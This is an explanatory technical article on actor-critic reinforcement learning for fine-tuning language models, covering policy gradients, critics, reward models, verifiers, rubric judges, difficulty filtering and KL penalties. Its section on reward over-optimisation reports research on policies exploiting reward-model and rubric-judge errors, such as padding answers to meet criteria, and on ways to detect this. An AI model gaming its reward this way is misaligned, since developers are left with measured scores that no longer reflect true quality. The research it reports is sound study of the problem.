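# Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Fine-Tuning Language Models

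## Policy gradients, actors and critics

Actor-critic fine-tuning is a form of reinforcement learning. A language model writes responses to prompts, an outside source gives each response a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The language model is the actor, or policy. A second network, the critic, is used only during training. It takes in a prompt and the part of the response written so far, and predicts the reward that the finished response will earn. The algorithm compares these predictions with the actual rewards to work out which parts of a response did better or worse than expected.

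The method comes late in the making of a language model. Such a model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any stretch of text it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole response $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used this factorisation to treat a language model as a policy that samples one token after another from a fixed prompt. Pretraining sets the parameters by next-token prediction on a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on a smaller set of demonstrations, which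 are prompts paired with responses worth imitating.

### What imitation leaves out

SFT raises the probability of the tokens in the demonstrations, but its objective has no term for the quality of a whole response that the model generates. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) traced several faults to this. The objective does not distinguish important errors from unimportant ones, so an invented fact may be penalized no more than an unexpected synonym. It also rewards the model for putting probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. Finally, the text the model continues in use differs from the text it trained on. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel et al., 2016) had already based its case on this last fault. Standard training supplies the correct previous tokens at every step ("teacher forcing"), but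 in use the model must continue from its own predictions, and one error leads to the next.

Training on a reward for the whole response addresses all of this, and the early gains were large. In the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time. The figure for a supervised model ten times the size was 43%. Some of the gain came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training for the 6.7-billion-parameter models.

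### Where the reward comes from

The oldest of the common reward sources in this line of work is the reward model, a network that gives a finished response a score. Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then trained the network to minimise

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred summary, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between two scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. The labels are also noisy. Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

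A verifier is a program that checks the response, such as an answer matcher for mathematics or a test suite for code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a reward that gives equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning inside designated tags. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them open to exploitation in large-scale training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards keeps the objective used with human feedback and replaces only the reward model.

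Many questions in medicine or science have no single correct answer, so developers use a rubric judge, a second language model that checks the response against a list of weighted criteria. The rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had 7 to 20 items for each prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for the score, which is the combined weight of the desired properties that are present and the undesired ones that are absent, divided by the total weight of all the properties. For example, if a rubric has two desired properties of weight 5 and 3 and one undesired property of weight 2, a response with only the first property earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

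### The policy gradient

Whatever its source, the reward enters the same objective, the average reward over prompts and over the responses that the policy writes to them:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Training needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which to move the parameters so that the average rises. The difficulty is that a test suite or a human judgment has no derivative, and that tokens are discrete, so nobody can nudge one slightly and watch the reward change. The probability of a response does have a derivative, and this is enough. For a single prompt, following the derivation by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*:

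$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$. This is the log-derivative trick, or in the vocabulary of Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, the score-function gradient estimator. What it buys is practical. The first sum runs over every possible response, far too many to list. The second is an average weighted by the policy's own probabilities, so a batch of sampled responses gives an estimate of it. And since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the gradient splits into one term per token:

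$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Each term points in the direction that makes one sampled token more likely, and the reward scales that term. An agent's text may also contain tool output, whose probabilities do not depend on $\theta$ and so drop out of the formula. The basic version of this estimator, REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

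### Baselines

REINFORCE's gradient estimate is correct on average, but individual samples are very noisy. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, each with probability 0.5, and the rewards are 11 and 10. The model computes the two probabilities from two raw scores, or logits. Raising the first answer's logit increases that answer's log-probability at a rate of 0.5 and decreases the second's at the same rate. Sampling the first answer therefore gives a gradient of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 for this logit, and sampling the second gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average is 0.25, which correctly favours the first answer slightly. But each sample's gradient is at least twenty times too large, and about half of the samples have the wrong sign. It takes 441 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the true gradient.

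Now subtract 10.5 from both rewards. The first answer gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second gives −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25. The average has not moved and the noise has gone. (With unequal probabilities, subtracting the average reward would usually leave some noise.) The number subtracted is a baseline, and the average survives for a general reason. Write $s$ for the text so far and $a$ for the next token. For any baseline $b(s)$ that does not depend on $a$,

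$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Action probabilities always sum to one, so subtracting the same baseline from the reward for every action doesn't change the gradient on average. Even a very inaccurate baseline only makes the gradient estimate noisier.

### The critic as a learned baseline

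The argument allows the baseline to differ from one position in the response to the next, and there is good reason to let it. A policy that solves a problem half the time has an expected reward of 0.5 when it starts writing. After a wrong step in the algebra, the expected reward may be close to zero. One number for the whole prompt misses this. The critic is a network $V_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$ of its own, that estimates the expected reward from the prompt and the text so far:

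$$V_\phi(x,y_{<t})\approx\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\mid x,y_{<t}\big]$$

Newcomers often confuse the critic with a reward model because both output scores. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them. A reward model scores a complete response and normally stays fixed. The critic estimates the expected reward at every position in a single pass over the text, and it has to keep training because the expected reward depends on how the current policy would finish the response.

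Two more terms make the critic's job precise. The *return* at a position is the sum of the rewards from there to the end. Fine-tuning of language models usually gives one reward at the end and does not discount it for delay, so, leaving aside any penalties added along the way, the return at every position is simply the final reward. The *advantage* of a token is the expected return after writing it, minus the expected return before:

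$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the policy writes token $a$ after text $s$ and then continues as usual. If the expected reward is 0.5 before a token and 0.8 after it, the token's advantage is 0.3. Replacing the reward with $A$ in the policy gradient leaves the gradient's average unchanged, and Lambert notes that it gives the lowest variance theoretically possible if $A$ can be computed accurately.

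In practice the critic is never exact, and the effect of its errors depends on how the algorithm uses it. Subtracting the critic's prediction from the observed reward doesn't bias the gradient, by the argument above. Bootstrapping replaces the observed reward with the critic's later predictions, which removes more noise but lets the critic's errors bias the gradient. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, stress that a larger batch of responses averages away noise but not bias.

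### Reward over-optimisation

Even a perfect critic would predict only the measured reward, which is rarely what developers care about. Reward over-optimisation occurs when the policy exploits errors in the reward, so that measured reward rises while true quality stalls or falls. Much of the literature calls this reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a stand-in for human judgment. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the truth (the "gold" reward) and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the policy then trained against the smaller ones. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. For reinforcement learning the gold reward followed

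$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and training beyond that point makes the responses worse.

More preference data increases the attainable gain in true reward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that this gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. Ten times the data therefore raises the KL divergence at which the gain levels off by only a fixed amount. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

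Rubric judges have the same weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a panel of three stronger models checked the judge's verdicts. Over training, the share of newly met criteria, as marked by the judge, that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a better judge, the share of rejected criteria stayed between 15% and 21%, but overall quality still suffered. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which summarizes the experiment, reports that the rubric judge preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to statements that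 a response should contain, so longer answers scored better. These runs used no critic, so the problem came from the reward.

A second, stronger judge that plays no part in training can help detect the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for the point where the two judges' scores diverge. A judge that is always too generous raises its scores by a constant amount, which cannot make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it gave those responses with and without the rubric. In training with the weak judge, the gap between these probabilities stopped closing partway through, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

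### From translation to agents

Bahdanau and colleagues applied the actor-critic scheme to text in 2016, training small recurrent networks to correct spelling and translate sentences. The reward for translation was based on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, and the critic received that reference as an extra input. Training both networks from scratch would have failed because a random actor gets almost no reward for the critic to learn from, and a random critic can't guide the actor. Bahdanau's team therefore pretrained the actor by imitation, froze it while the critic learned from its samples, and then trained the two together. The results were mixed on whether to rely on the critic's own predictions or use the critic only as a baseline. On a small German–English dataset, with the actor picking the most likely token at each step, full actor-critic training raised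 BLEU from 19.33 to 21.66, while the baseline variant reached 22.24. On a much larger English–French dataset, where both methods kept an imitation term, full actor-critic training reached 30.85, compared with 29.83 for the baseline variant and 29.33 for imitation alone.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues brought human preferences into language-model fine-tuning by training GPT-2 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy. After 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's output to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) also used PPO. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* showed strong reasoning from GRPO, a method that replaces the critic with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Most open-source developers then dropped their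 critics, citing, according to Wei and colleagues, lower memory use, simpler code and distrust of the critic's estimates. *Le Critique* (2026) identifies two drawbacks of the change, the loss of fine-grained credit within a response and the wait for the slowest response in each group. That wait is a greater problem in long agent tasks, and in 2026 researchers began using critics again. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) matched or beat a group baseline on mathematics with one response per prompt, and the critic-based method in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) was used in training the open model GLM-5.2.

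## Prompts as starting states and tokens as actions

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. The description lists the states a learner can be in, the actions open to it in each state, the rule that determines the next state, and the reward. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything needed to predict what follows. Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, set out text generation in this form for pretrained language models, and Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, use nearly the same version:

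- The state $s_t$ is the prompt followed by the tokens written so far, $(x, y_{<t})$. The first state is the prompt alone.
- The action is the next token, $y_t$.
- The transition appends that token to the text. It is certain: the same state and action always lead to the same next state.
- The reward is zero until the response ends, and then it is $r(x,y)$.

A response ends when the policy generates a special end token or reaches a length limit. The number of possible actions is large for reinforcement learning, about 32,000 tokens for T5 and 50,000 for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected this was a main cause of unstable training and got steadier results by blocking the least likely tokens at each step.

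Certain transitions make the critic's job easier. In a game with dice, the value of a move is an average over everything that might happen next. In text, writing token $y_t$ leads to exactly one new state, so the value of the action is the value of that state. Before the last token, where no reward has arrived yet, the advantage is therefore

$$A(s_t,y_t)=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The critic only needs to output one number for each prefix, rather than a separate number for each of the 50,000 possible tokens.

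Most reinforcement learning also discounts delayed rewards, multiplying them by a factor $\gamma<1$ for each step of delay. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a response of 1,000 tokens, the first token would receive about 0.00004 of the final reward. Lambert explains that fine-tuning on human feedback nearly always sets $\gamma=1$ because the reward is for the response as a whole, so there is no good reason to count the early tokens less. He expects discounting may return for agents, whose tool calls and web searches are separate decisions with different long-term effects.

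### The whole response as one action

The same task can be described more simply by treating the whole response as a single action. The policy receives a prompt, produces a response, and collects a reward, which ends the episode. This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, where one pull brings one payout. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, calls its environment a bandit. But the training used PPO, a critic, and a penalty at every token, all of which belong to the token view, so a paper's name for its environment is a poor guide to its algorithm.

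Both views have the same objective and give the same gradient on average, but they need different baselines. The bandit view needs one number per prompt, the expected reward $V(x)$. The average reward of several responses to the prompt estimates it well enough, so methods with a group baseline need no critic. The token view needs a value for every prefix. A policy rarely writes the same long prefix twice, so the batch rarely contains several continuations of the same long prefix to average. A critic can still estimate the value by generalising from similar prefixes. The alternative is to sample fresh continuations from each prefix, which requires far more generation.

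A short sum connects the two. Adding up the advantages of all the tokens in a response cancels every intermediate value and leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}A(s_t,y_t)=r(x,y)-V(x)$$

The right-hand side is the advantage of the whole response in the bandit view. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, and in one response the second reasoning step raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1. An exact critic would assign that step an advantage of 0.5 and every other step an advantage of 0. Bandit-style training assigns 0.5 to every token, including those that didn't change the chance of success.

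Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the chance of success after each reasoning step on some of the competition problems in the MATH dataset, and found that most steps barely changed it. Credit misplaced on such steps averages out over many responses, so it makes training noisier without biasing it.

### The prompt set

In both views an episode begins with a prompt, so the set of training prompts is the distribution of starting states. Lambert writes the objective in a form that makes this explicit:

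$$J(\theta)=\sum_x d_0(x)\,V^{\pi_\theta}(x)$$

Here $d_0(x)$ is the probability of drawing prompt $x$. Training improves the average reward over these prompts, weighted by $d_0(x)$. Anything the policy learns about other prompts comes from generalisation.

Prompts for reinforcement learning don't need example responses, because the policy generates the responses and the reward model scores them. Ouyang and colleagues used three separate datasets: about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 with human rankings for the reward model, and 31,000 without human labels for PPO. The PPO prompts all came from customers of OpenAI's API. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, allowed at most 200 per user, and filtered out personal information.

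A verifier needs only a final answer to check against. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 17,000 mathematics problems for *DAPO*, a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, and used a language model to rewrite them so that every answer was an integer. For example, the model changed a problem with the answer $11-2\sqrt{6}$ to require $k+m+n$, where the original answer has the form $k-m\sqrt{n}$. The new answer is 19. Integers are easy to parse, so fewer correct responses lose their reward because of formatting differences.

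The mix of prompts also matters. Ouyang and colleagues compared their supervised model with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, and found that the FLAN and T0 versions did slightly worse on customers' prompts. The team attributed this to a difference in tasks. Classification and question answering dominate the public collections but made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the datasets also differ in their responses. PPO on customers' prompts made the model worse at several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French–English translation, but mixing pretraining updates into the PPO updates reversed most of the decline.

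### Pass rates and the learning signal

With a verifier, a prompt's difficulty for a given policy is easy to measure. The pass rate $p$ is the share of the policy's responses that are correct. If correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones 0, then $V(x)=p$. Three cases show how much a prompt can teach:

- At $p=0$ every response earns 0 and the baseline is 0, so every advantage is 0 and nothing changes.
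- At $p=1$ every response earns 1 and the baseline is 1, so again nothing changes.
- At $p=0.5$ correct responses have an advantage of 0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. The policy moves towards the first kind and away from the second.

For values in between, the policy gradient for a single prompt takes a convenient form:

$$\nabla_\theta p=p(1-p)\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{correct}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{wrong}\big]\Big)$$

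This follows from the policy gradient and the fact that $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over all responses. The bracketed term is the direction that separates correct responses from wrong ones. The factor in front peaks at 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

The formula describes the true gradient, so it applies with or without a critic. If the policy never solves a problem, every prefix it writes has a true value of zero, which an accurate critic will predict. An inaccurate critic will produce nonzero advantages, but these reflect only its errors.

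Group baselines face a further problem. When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, the group contributes nothing, even if the true pass rate lies between 0 and 1. With 16 responses to a prompt, the chance of getting at least one correct and one wrong response is $1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}$:

| Pass rate $p$ | Factor $p(1-p)$ | Chance that a group of 16 has mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0% |
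| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | over 99.9% |

Very hard prompts are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each DAPO problem, and it solved fewer than half of the problems at least once. This is less of a problem with reward models, because their scores are graded and two responses rarely tie.

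### Filtering by difficulty

One remedy is to measure pass rates before training and leave out prompts with very high or very low pass rates, but these rates change as the policy improves. Yu and colleagues found that the share of prompts with only correct responses kept rising during training, so the number of useful prompts per batch kept falling.

DAPO therefore filters during training, a technique called dynamic sampling. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. The algorithm discards every prompt whose responses are all correct or all wrong, then draws new prompts until the batch is full. To measure the effect, the DAPO paper starts from GRPO with the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B and adds five changes one at a time. The first four raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 42. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised it to 50. This was the largest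 single gain, though it may partly depend on the other four changes.

The extra sampling added little time. Training needed fewer steps to reach the same score. Each step took only slightly longer, because the few longest responses determine how long a batch takes to generate. This explanation holds only when the whole system waits for the batch to finish. If generation and training run side by side, every discarded response uses capacity that could have produced a useful one.

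The more serious objection is that filtering tends to remove hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size steers training towards problems of middling difficulty, since hard prompts nearly always produce groups with uniform rewards. At a pass rate of 1%, all 16 responses in a group are wrong 85% of the time. The paper therefore varies the number of responses by prompt. With 256 responses, the same prompt would give mixed rewards 92% of the time, but this would take sixteen times as much sampling. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the group at 16 and enlarges the advantage of the rare correct responses that survive DAPO's filter. That change takes fewer than 30 lines of code, but it only works when the group contains at least one correct response.

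Qu and colleagues found that adding easier problems to the training set made a model improve less on hard ones. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct only on 256 problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts raised its pass rate on those problems to 13.6%. When the training set also included 256 easier problems, the pass rate reached only 8.2%, and with 1,000 easier problems it reached 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which updates favour the prompts that already earn reward and hold back progress on the others. Over the same three runs, the score on AIME 2025 rose from 49.6% to 57.2% and then 61.9%, so a developer checking only AIME would have missed the decline on the hard problems.

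Qu and colleagues also tried to make the policy more random, using a bonus for less predictable tokens, looser limits on each update, and a reward for solving a problem at least once in several attempts. None of these made more of the hard problems solvable either.

### Starting from a partial response

Training can also reach hard problems by restarting from partway through a text. The state is only text, so feeding a prefix back into the model restores that state exactly. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning environments can only restart from the beginning. Agents that change files or websites lose this advantage, because restoring the text does not restore the files or websites.

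Training can therefore begin partway through a good response. The algorithm cuts a demonstration at some point and has the policy write the rest. The reward depends on the outcome as usual, and only the newly written tokens receive a gradient. $d_0$ now includes partial responses as well as bare prompts. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the policy gets each one right half the time. It succeeds once in 1,024 attempts when it starts from the prompt, but once in four when it is given the first eight steps.

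*Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used PPO with starting points that moved in stages from the end of a demonstration towards its beginning. In principle, the policy always has to learn only a short new stretch before it reaches steps it has already learned. But accuracy dropped sharply at each change of stage, and the staged version was only slightly better than ordinary PPO. Mixing all the starting points from the outset worked better, and with the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.1 points on eight reasoning tasks.

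The idea also works with reward models. In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, starting each rollout at a random point in a human-written summary. They left the rest of PPO, including the critic, unchanged. GPT-4 judged the resulting summaries better than the human ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for ordinary PPO. The two policies had drifted about equally far from the supervised model, so the gain did not come from allowing more drift. In a smaller test with one run per setting, this win rate rose unevenly with the share of rollouts that began partway through a summary, from 60.7% with none to 68.5% with all.

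Both methods use PPO, so their critics also learn from the restarted rollouts. Each critic therefore estimates how well the current policy would finish a human-written prefix.

The two main successors, both from early 2026 and with an author in common, target problems the policy almost never solves. Neither uses a critic in its experiments. In POPE, Qu and colleagues give the policy the opening of a human-written solution and an instruction to build on it. They find the shortest opening from which the untrained model succeeds at least once, then train on equal numbers of problems with and without this help. When the 256 hard problems were tested without help, the pass rate rose from 13.6% to 15.5%, and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 32.9% to 42.5%. The effect was largest when training also included 1,000 easier problems, with a pass rate on the hard ones of 14.0%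 instead of 2.2%. The score on HMMT 2025, a harder competition than AIME, rose from 37.0% to 40.5%, while the AIME 2025 score barely changed.

Human solutions were useful only as starting points. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned the model to imitate the full solutions, its pass rate on the hard problems was 2.0%, and its AIME score fell well below that of the untrained model.

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, take the openings from a model's own correct solutions. They chose 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts, and kept sampling until each had one correct solution. They then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and trained on the 3,000 partial solutions together with the 1,000 original problems. The strongest alternative imitated the correct solutions first and then ran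 ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method, PrefixRL, reached the same training reward with half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. At equal computation, its final accuracy on the original problems was more than 45 points higher. The score on AIME 2025 rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

Setlur and colleagues tested whether practice on partial solutions helps a policy solve full problems by training it on nothing else. Its accuracy on the full problems rose, though slowly when all the supplied openings were long. The policy also did more than copy the openings. On one problem, it first used a theorem that many of them mentioned, then gradually switched to another that had appeared in fewer than 2% of its responses. Qu and colleagues found a possible reason for the transfer to full problems. When they told the policy not to repeat or revisit any of the supplied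 text, it solved more problems with an opening supplied and fewer without one. Going back over the opening seems to teach the policy how to handle states it can reach by itself.

Setlur and colleagues also prove that the best policy for the mixed objective is the best policy for the original problems, provided that the supplied solutions are correct and the network can represent a policy that would write them. Their analysis of sample efficiency does use a critic, fitted to rollouts from the partial solutions. In the worst case, the number of samples ordinary training needs grows exponentially with response length. A model trained from partial solutions avoids this by learning the last steps first. The experiments cover only mathematics with checkable answers and models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They also require correct solutions to cut up, which may not exist for the hardest problems.

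### Prompts that come only once

Group baselines, difficulty filters and restarts all require the developer to be able to return to a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues could do so because they had stored their customers' prompts and used a reward model to score each new response. A developer can't score new responses this way when the reward is the reaction of the person who sent the prompt. For example, a programmer who receives a code suggestion keeps it or deletes it, and the developer has no way to find out what the programmer would have done with fifteen other suggestions. Similarly, after an agent sends an email or places an order, the developer can't find out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

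Each prompt then brings one response and one reward. With no group to average and no pass rate to filter on, the baseline has to come from other prompts. The simplest choice is an average of recent rewards, but this ignores differences in difficulty, so the policy gets credit for easy prompts and blame for hard ones. A critic can estimate the difficulty of a new prompt from its text if it has trained on enough similar ones.

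## Starting the policy from a supervised fine-tuned model

The policy learns only from the responses it generates. A network with random parameters would pick each token almost uniformly from a vocabulary of about 50,000. If only one particular ten-token answer earned a reward, this network would produce it about once in $10^{47}$ attempts, while a model that gives each of the ten tokens a probability of 0.8 would produce it about once in nine. Most real tasks accept many different answers, but random text almost never contains any of them, so the pass rate and the gradient would both be zero in practice.

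The policy therefore begins as a copy of a model that already succeeds some of the time. Ziegler and colleagues started from a pretrained GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For their writing-style tasks, they first trained it further on a collection of books. Later work on human feedback has usually started from an SFT model.

The best supervised model may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with an SFT model trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations. They started PPO from a separate model, trained for only two passes with 10% pretraining data mixed in, because this helped the later training.

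### The reference model and the KL penalty

The developer also makes a second copy of the starting model and never updates it. This is the reference model. It writes no responses of its own. When the policy has written a response, the reference model computes the probability that it would have given to each token, and the algorithm charges the policy for the difference. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the reward $r(x,y)$ with

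$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

Like the policy gradient, the penalty splits into one term per token. In the usual implementation, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, each token carries its own charge and the last one also receives the score for the whole response:

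$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+\begin{cases}r(x,y)&\text{if }t=T\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_t$ is again the prompt followed by the tokens written so far. InstructGPT used $\beta=0.02$. With that value, if the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the penalty is $0.02\times\log 2$, or about 0.014. If the policy gives it 0.15 instead, the token gets a bonus of the same size. On average, the penalties are at least as large as the bonuses, because a KL divergence is never negative.

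The penalty also changes the critic's target. The return at each position is now the final reward minus the penalties on all the tokens still to come, and the critic learns to predict this return.

A fixed $\beta$ does not fix the amount of drift. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same coefficient and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let $\beta$ adjust:

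$$e_t=\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}(\pi_t,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

Here "clip" limits values to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. Suppose the target is 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) and the policy's divergence has reached 15. The relative error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. If the divergence stays at 15 nats, $\beta$ doubles after 35 updates. The target was 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. For summaries, the team kept $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

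In these experiments, the penalty kept the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The team also relied on it to keep continuations coherent, since labelers judged only their style. Without the penalty, the policy trained for positive sentiment wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!". Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness also produced gibberish.

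### The optimum of the penalised objective

For a single prompt, the penalised objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving the first equation for $r(x,y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

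The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Its probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled to add up to one. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) gives the same solution for rewards of 0 and 1 from a verifier, and notes that $Z(x)$ is intractable because it sums over every possible response. PPO instead approaches the solution by gradient steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no critic, starts from the same formula.

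For example, a prompt might have two possible answers with rewards of 1 and 0, each given probability 0.5 by the reference model. With $\beta=0.5$, the weights are $0.5\,e^{2}\approx3.69$ and $0.5\,e^{0}=0.5$, which normalize to about 0.88 and 0.12, so the best policy still gives the wrong answer 12% of the time. A policy that always gave the right answer would get a reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of $0.5\log 2\approx0.35$, for a total of 0.65, which is lower than the best policy's total of 0.72 (an expected reward of 0.88 minus a penalty of 0.16).

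With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the optimal policy solves it 0.7% of the time at $\beta=0.5$ and 96% of the time at $\beta=0.1$. A small coefficient therefore allows a large improvement, provided that the reference model succeeds at all. A response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability under the optimal policy at any $\beta$.

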